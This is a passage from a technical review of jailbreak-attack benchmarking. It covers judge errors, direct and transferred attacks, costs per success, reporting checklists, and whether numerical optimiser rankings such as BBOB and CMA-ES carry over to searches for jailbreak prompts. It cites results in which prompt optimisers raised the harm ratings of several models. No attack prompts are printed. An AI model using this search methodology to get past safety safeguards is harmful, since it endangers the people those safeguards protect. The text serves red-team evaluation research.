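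The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On 859 responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, and some of the reported rates are lower. Correcting those rates for the judge's errors would make them negative. The true size of the gap is therefore uncertain, especially if the judge's error rates differ between ordinary and attacked responses.

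### Direct and transferred attacks

In a direct attack, the search queries the model that the tester reports on, so it can adapt to that model's responses. In a transferred attack, the search develops a prompt on one model and the tester then sends it to another, the target. This approach needs few calls to the target and is harder for the target's provider to notice during development.

A table that mixes ASRs for transferred prompts with ASRs for direct searches can mislead readers. A model that resists prompts developed on other models may still fail when a search targets it directly. Maple and colleagues had trouble reproducing some published success rates, partly because attacks optimised for one model did not always work on others. However, *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for one model worked unchanged on its successor.

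A benchmark that mainly measures transfer should exclude the models used to develop its attacks, since those attacks have in effect been tuned on them. The MLCommons benchmark has this rule, but it was accidentally broken once, when one attack used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to generate prompts and the same model was among the eight under test. Maple and colleagues found the overlap after collecting the responses. They kept the model in the results and warned that its gap might be too large.

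Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish transfer between models from transfer between requests. If a tester develops a prompt by calling the target model on 100 requests and then tries it on the same model with 50 new ones, the attack is direct with respect to the model but transferred with respect to the requests. Testers should report whether an attack was direct or transferred in each respect.

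### Counting the cost

Attacks with the same ASR can differ greatly in cost. Suppose a test makes 2,400 calls to a target model at one cent each and succeeds on 30 requests. The target calls cost $0.80 per success. The search also makes 2,400 calls to an attacker model at half a cent each and 2,400 to a judge at a quarter of a cent each, and tuning took another 3,000 calls to each of the three. The total is $94.50, or $3.15 per success.

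An average can also hide how hard the first success was. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests models for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. Dividing the total spent by the number found gives an average cost, but most attackers need only one, and many of those found may be slight variants of each other. If a tester spends $800 finding the first jailbreak and $200 finding 99 variants, the average is $10. The leaderboard therefore estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models failed for less than $300 each, while the other two resisted the attacks.

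### What a report should disclose

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sets out a detailed record for anyone who wants to check or repeat a test. Combined with the points above, it gives this list:

- the definition of success, the counting rule, and whether the percentage refers to requests or individual responses
- the harmful requests, how the tester chose them, and which ones served for tuning
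- the exact target model, its system prompt, filters and sampling settings, and the test dates
- the attacker's access, and whether the attack was direct or transferred
- every combination of attack settings tried, with the number of streams, the query budget and the stopping rule
- the final judge's version, instructions and threshold, its error rates for each target and attack, and any role it had in guiding the search
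- results for the unchanged requests, with one response each and with as many responses as the attack received
- the result for each request in each complete run, with confidence intervals
- all calls to the target, attacker and judge models, including failed calls, retries and tuning, along with tokens, gradient calculations and total cost.

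## Whether optimiser benchmarks predict performance on prompts

Search algorithms that do well on numerical optimisation benchmarks may not do well on jailbreak prompts, because the candidates in those benchmarks are lists of numbers rather than text. A tester may still use the benchmark rankings to choose an algorithm, since researchers in numerical optimisation have run standard comparisons for years, while jailbreak studies rarely compare algorithms under equal conditions.

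### How researchers rank numerical optimisers

The best-known test problems are the Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking (BBOB) functions. Finck, Hansen and colleagues (2009), in *Function definitions*, describe 24 without noise. The simplest is the sphere function,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} (x_i - o_i)^2 + f_{\text{opt}},$$

where $x$ is a candidate made of $D$ numbers, $o$ is the hidden position of the best candidate and $f_{\text{opt}}$ is its value. Lower values are better. Other functions have long curved valleys, flat steps or a hundred misleading peaks. The software that runs the tests, COCO, counts how many calls an algorithm needs to reach each of a series of target values.

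*Real-Parameter Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking 2009* (Hansen, Finck and colleagues, 2009) defines a further 30 functions with noise. It adds three kinds of noise to eight basic functions, and also tests two of the eight with milder noise. According to the software library OptunaHub, the noisy suite covers 2 to 40 dimensions, with 15 versions of each function.

Competitions at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) use their own test functions. They usually give every algorithm the same number of function calls and compare the final errors. An algorithm that improves quickly and then stalls can therefore rank well in a competition that allows few calls and badly on BBOB's hardest targets.

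### What No Free Lunch does and doesn't imply

People often cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, as a reason to distrust all such rankings. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) summarises the theorem as saying that all algorithms that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average over all possible functions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state more precisely that average performance is equal over a set of functions if and only if each function is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". This means that for every function in the set, the set also contains every function made by shuffling the same scores among the candidates.

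Suppose that exactly one of three prompts, A, B and C, works, and that each is equally likely to work. If a tester tries them in any order, the working prompt is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the search takes two calls on average. Now suppose that C never works, and that A and B are equally likely to work. The set of possibilities is no longer closed under permutation, and the order matters. Trying A, B and then C takes 1.5 calls on average, while starting with C takes 2.5.

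Jailbreak prompts would meet the condition only if successful prompts were as likely to be scattered at random across all texts, including gibberish, as to be concentrated among prompts with similar meanings. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, argue that practical problems are unlikely to be closed under permutation. Sets of problems that are closed under permutation are also rare. With ten candidates that each score 0 or 1, only 2,047 of the roughly $10^{308}$ possible sets are closed. Jailbreak searches also send the same prompt more than once, whereas the theorem assumes that no candidate is tested twice.

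The theorem implies that an algorithm can only outperform others by exploiting some structure in the problems. A BBOB ranking will therefore carry over to prompts if they share the structure that the winning algorithm exploited. The theorem doesn't imply that all algorithms are equally good at finding jailbreaks, that nothing can beat random search, or that BBOB rankings fail to carry over.

### Algorithms that favour the centre

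Sometimes that structure is an accident of the benchmark. Many older test functions have their best point at the centre of the search space, where every coordinate is zero. An update rule that halves every coordinate turns (4, −2) into (2, −1), then (1, −0.5), and soon gets very close to the centre without using the scores.

Jakub Kůdela drew attention to the problem in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. His test runs an algorithm twice on each of 13 functions, moving the best point by 10% of the search range for the second run, and divides the second error by the first. If the typical ratio is above 10, the algorithm has a centre bias. Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, found this bias in 47 of 90 methods, the earliest of them from 2012.

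Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026) repeated the test on a larger collection in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*. In five dimensions, the test flagged 149 of 325 human-designed algorithms. The grey wolf optimiser, which critics of metaphor-based algorithms have singled out, had a ratio of 919. The test didn't flag particle swarm optimisation, differential evolution (which adds the difference between two candidates to a third) or CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which directions of change have worked.

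Only six of the 312 algorithms written by language models had the bias, but most of the 312 had won earlier searches, whereas the human-designed algorithms were library defaults. Xu and colleagues also found that two libraries' versions of the grey wolf optimiser had errors of 0.001 and 6,500 on the same shifted sphere function. A ranking may therefore partly reflect an algorithm's implementation rather than the algorithm itself.

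*A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) notes that modern suites reduce the problem by moving the best point. Some of the problem remains in BBOB, and *LLaMEA-BO* (Li, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) left some BBOB functions out of its search for new algorithms because their best points lie near the centre.

A prompt search can have a similar advantage, even though text has no centre. If its starting prompts already work on many models, or the best option comes first in every list, even a poor update rule will look effective. Changing the starting prompts and shuffling the lists serve the same purpose as moving the best point in an optimiser benchmark.

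### What changes when candidates are prompts

| | Numerical test functions | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between candidates | Exact | Depends on the measure chosen |
| Dimension | Fixed, usually 2 to 40 | Depends on how the tester encodes the text |
| Calls per search | Often tens of thousands | Often fewer than 200 |
| Score | A precise number | Often just success or failure |
| Errors in the score | Random | Random, plus the judge's bias |
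| Objective | Never changes | Changes if the provider updates the model |

An algorithm that succeeds on benchmarks by using the distance between candidates can lose that advantage on prompts, where the options may have no meaningful distance between them. Particle swarm optimisation, for example, can't use its momentum on a list of unordered options.

An optimiser's performance depends on both the number of dimensions and the number of calls it can make. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually stretches it in promising directions. In 40 dimensions, 820 numbers describe the distribution's shape, far too many to learn in 160 calls. A prompt search might have fewer dimensions that matter, perhaps only which instructions to include and in what order. But with so few calls, the best algorithm may be one that improves quickly at first, even if others would overtake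 it in a longer run.

Even BBOB's flattest function, the "step ellipsoid", gives more guidance than a yes-or-no score. It consists of plateaus of different heights, so its value improves when a search moves to a better plateau. With a yes-or-no score, prompts that always fail all score zero, so a search has no basis for choosing between them.

The noise in the BBOB suite is also unusually convenient. In the simplest version, a candidate with true error $f$ gets the score

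$$f \times e^{\beta Z},$$

where $Z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength. The noise shrinks in proportion to the error, and all three kinds disappear once the error falls below $10^{-8}$. Yes-or-no scores do the opposite and get noisier as a search moves from hopeless prompts towards those that work half the time.

Hansen and colleagues also designed the noise so that any reasonable way of summarising the scores ranks candidates in the same order. This holds for success rates, since a prompt that works half the time is better by any standard than one that works 30% of the time, but it may not hold for graded scores. If one prompt always scores 5 out of 10 and another scores 10 on 40% of calls and 0 otherwise, the first has the higher average, but only the second can pass a threshold of 8.

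A biased judge is worse, because it can consistently rank the wrong prompt first. The closest equivalent in numerical benchmarks is "frozen" noise, which gives a candidate the same wrong score every time. COCO has recently added it as an option, and *How robust is UOBYQA to worsening frozen noise* found that it did surprisingly little harm to one algorithm on some BBOB functions. But those functions were otherwise smooth enough to guide the search, and the errors varied randomly between candidates, whereas a judge's errors tend to favour whole classes of response.

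### Language models that propose numbers

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, directly compare language models with classical algorithms on four BBOB functions (Sphere, Rosenbrock, Discus and Schwefel). In each round, each language model received the earlier candidates with their scores and generated eight new lists of numbers. Every method got 1,608 evaluations per run, and each combination was run five times.

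The measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$r = \frac{f_{\text{init}} - f_{\text{best}}}{f_{\text{init}} - f_{\text{opt}}},$$

where $f_{\text{init}}$ is the best value in the random starting set, $f_{\text{best}}$ the best found by the end, and $f_{\text{opt}}$ the best possible. The table gives the average over the four functions.

| Method | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
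|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Particle swarm | 0.968 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Differential evolution | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.883 |
| Random search | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.864 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.896 | 0.681 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.619 | 0.583 | 0.529 |

Random search beat all three language models on average in every dimension. The models took 12 to 30 minutes per run, compared with a few seconds for random search. Qwen3.5 gave output that the program couldn't read in 690 of 12,000 calls, and made little or no progress in 16 of its 60 runs.

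The measure understates how far the weaker methods fall behind. On Discus, where errors start at around 100,000, random search scored 0.992 in ten dimensions even though it was still hundreds of units from the best value. A logarithmic measure would separate it much further from CMA-ES.

These results don't settle whether language models or CMA-ES would be better at proposing text. Zhang and colleagues asked the models for long lists of decimals with their reasoning switched off or at its minimum. BBOB hides the best point at an arbitrary position, so general knowledge doesn't help to find it. With prompts, a language model can use what it has learned about the meaning of words. CMA-ES outputs only numbers, so it would need a fixed list of options or another model to turn them into text, and the result would depend heavily on that conversion.

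The same survey shows how much the form of the task matters. When the language models only had to choose from a short list how far a simple evolution strategy should move, they averaged 0.495 to 0.511, compared with 0.417 for a fixed setting and 0.442 for the best controller trained for the task. Language models can also do well on BBOB by writing the optimiser instead of supplying the numbers. The programs that Li and colleagues evolved beat established methods on 19 of the 24 functions in five dimensions, although the search had used ten of those functions to select programs.

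### Three strategies on three prompt tasks

Comparisons on prompts are more relevant, even when the tasks are harmless. Before using SAGE on a mental-health chatbot, Zhu and colleagues compared it with two simpler strategies. All three ran for ten rounds. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three new prompts, and the best one replaced the current prompt only if it performed better.

The "random search" is guided, since the model is given the current prompt and a summary of its errors. The genetic algorithm also combines pairs of prompts. SAGE uses a team of agents that write code to analyse the errors before proposing changes. The tasks were translating financial formulas into code, classifying financial terms, and completing jobs in simulated apps. Each figure is an average over three runs.

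| Task | Test items | Random search | Genetic algorithm | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 200 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Financial terms | 441 | 77.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Apps | 168 | 78.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

A different strategy scored highest on each task, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that no single strategy dominates. But the largest gaps between strategies are about two, six and three test items. The standard error of a single score is 2.5, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points respectively, larger than any of the gaps.

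Because the strategies used the same items, a paired comparison is more precise. Hu and Tang give the variance of the difference between two prompts as

$$\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n},$$

where $q$ is the share of items on which only one prompt succeeds, $\Delta$ is the true difference in accuracy and $n$ is the number of items. If $q$ is 10%, the standard errors are about 2.2, 1.5 and 2.4 points. Averaging three runs could at best reduce them to 1.3, 0.9 and 1.4, and the largest gaps, at 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8 points, would still be less than two standard errors. The two larger gaps would stand out only if the prompts disagreed on very few items, around 3%, and averaging helped as much as it possibly could.

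The order would also often change between tasks by chance. If the three strategies were equally good, each task would have a different winner 22% of the time, and one strategy would win all three only 11% of the time. The results are good evidence that the strategies perform similarly, but weak evidence that different tasks need different strategies.

Zhu and colleagues also measured each task's fitness landscape, the pattern of scores over the search space. A landscape is smooth if similar prompts score alike and rugged if they don't. For prompts separated by a distance $d$ between their embeddings, they calculated half the average squared difference in accuracy, $\gamma(d)$, and fitted the curve

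$$\gamma(d) = c_0 + c_1\big(1 - e^{-d/a}\big).$$

The constant $c_0$ represents noise, and $c_1$ represents the variation that depends on distance. The range $a$ shows how far apart prompts can be before their scores become largely unrelated. It was 0.17 for formulas, 0.18 for apps and 0.66 for financial terms. For two prompts 0.3 apart, the curves imply that scores on the same task have a correlation of about 0.2 for formulas and apps, and 0.64 for financial terms.

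The formula and app tasks were equally rugged, but different strategies scored best on them, so ruggedness didn't predict the best strategy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of error matters more, and that SAGE's analysis helps when one mistake leads to another. Their study can't test either idea because it covered only three tasks and none had a clear winner. They also measured only prompts that the searches had kept, which may not represent the whole landscape.

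The method could be misleading on jailbreaks. If nearly every prompt fails, $\gamma(d)$ is close to zero at all distances, which makes a flat landscape look smooth.

### Changing the model instead of the algorithm

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, kept the evolutionary algorithm fixed and varied the language model that writes new candidates. They compared 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, finding equations and two kinds of prompt optimisation. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten candidates per run, producing 72,000 candidates in total.

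Models that solved a task equally well without search often reached very different final scores with it. The best predictor of the final score was how often a generation improved on the best score so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's initial ability. Novelty, measured by how much a candidate differed from all earlier ones, had almost no predictive value and helped only when the search stayed within a small region.

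The first finding is partly arithmetic, since the best score can rise only through such improvements. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger support with an experiment that replaced some of the new candidates with ones from a model of similar initial ability that improved on its parents less often. Results got steadily worse on route planning and on packing items into bins, but the effect was weaker and less consistent on the prompt task. They acknowledge that swapping models may also have changed other things.

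This suggests that a tester's choice of attacker model can matter under any update rule. It is less clear that steady refinement works for jailbreaks, because both prompt tasks, summarising dialogues and simplifying text, had graded scores that reflect small improvements a yes-or-no judge would miss.

### Ordinary prompt optimisers in a safety test

*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper at the language-processing conference EACL, applied three optimisers designed for ordinary tasks to safety testing. MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and examples, and GEPA has a language model criticise and evolve prompts. The third, SIMBA, comes from the same software library as the other two.

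The searches changed the system prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do, and used 150 harmful requests for training. GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each response from 0 to 1. The table gives the average ratings.

| Target model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
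| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

All three optimisers raised the danger rating on every model, so methods built for harmless tasks can find safety failures. The optimisers' ranking is less certain. Shamsi and colleagues describe a consistent order of SIMBA, GEPA and MIPROv2, but their figures put GEPA second on two models and MIPROv2 second on the other two.

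SIMBA came first on all four. If the optimisers were equally good and the four results independent, the chance of any one optimiser winning all four would be only 4%. But each search ran once, and SIMBA's lead may reflect the optimisers' different settings: "medium" for MIPROv2, "light" for GEPA, and up to four steps for SIMBA. The same GPT-5.1 rating was used to guide the searches and measure the results, and only 25 responses were checked manually.

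Two of the optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also appear in Zhu and colleagues' study, which allows a rough check of whether rankings on ordinary tasks carry over to the safety test. In that study, GEPA beat MIPROv2 by 2.0 points on formulas and 1.2 on financial terms. In the safety test, each beat the other on two models. The ranking on ordinary tasks therefore did not predict the safety results, although leads that small may have been due to chance.

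Overfitting can distort such rankings further, because it affects some optimisers more than others. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA and MIPROv2 only 16 validation items, the scores on those items overstated the gains by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

### Lessons and rankings

Random baselines, comparisons at several budgets and the remedies for noise should be as useful for prompts as for numbers, because fair comparison doesn't depend on what the candidates are. Molina, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) list inadequate benchmarking and overfitting to particular problems among the core faults of evolutionary computation, and jailbreak studies have the same faults.

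Optimiser rankings and recommended settings may not carry over to prompt search. CMA-ES leads on numerical functions because it learns useful search directions from many calls, but a prompt search may lack both useful directions and enough calls to learn them. A population size that suits 50,000 evaluations could use up half of a 160-call budget before the first selection. General strategies, such as making small changes to good candidates, probably carry over to some extent. They should help when similar prompts get similar scores and the guiding score reflects partial progress.

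### A direct test

An experiment could measure how well rankings carry over from optimiser benchmarks to prompts by running the same update rules on both. For the prompts, the tester would prepare ten lists of six options each. A fixed program would turn any combination of options into text, so the comparison between rules would not depend on an attacker model.

Five rules would be enough to start with:

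- random choice without repeats
- random changes to the best candidate so far
- a genetic algorithm
- a particle swarm adapted to lists
- a method that gradually raises the probability of options that have scored well.

As in the swarm comparison proposed earlier, the optimisers would differ only in their update rule, and the main results would come from requests on which every starting candidate fails. Each optimiser would get 160 calls per request. The same programs would then search the BBOB functions in ten dimensions, with each coordinate limited to six values and the same limit of 160 calls.

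A third condition would shuffle the six values in each dimension of the BBOB functions, so that neighbouring values no longer have similar effects. If shuffling alone makes the optimisers rank as they do on prompts, the lack of a natural order explains the difference between the two rankings.

Ranking the rules reliably requires many requests. Suppose one rule succeeds on 60% of requests and another on 50%, and that on 30% of requests one succeeds and the other fails. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 230 requests. With five rules and up to 160 calls per rule on each request, a single run on one target model could use up to 184,000 calls.

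Spearman's rank correlation can then compare the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2 - 1)},$$

where $k$ is the number of rules and $d_i$ is the difference between rule $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

Five algorithms can be ranked in 120 orders. If the benchmark ranking were unrelated to the ranking on prompts, a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 2 times in 120, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.017. If one adjacent pair is swapped, $\rho$ is still 0.9, but 10 of the 120 orders are at least that extreme and the p-value is 0.083. With five algorithms, only a perfect match would therefore be significant evidence at the 5% level that the benchmark ranking carries over to prompts.

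More requests would make each ranking more reliable, but only comparing more algorithms would change this limit. With eight algorithms, a correlation of about 0.74 meets the threshold, so the rankings can differ in several places and still pass. A correlation below the threshold wouldn't show that rankings fail to carry over from benchmarks to prompts, particularly if some of the algorithms perform almost equally well.
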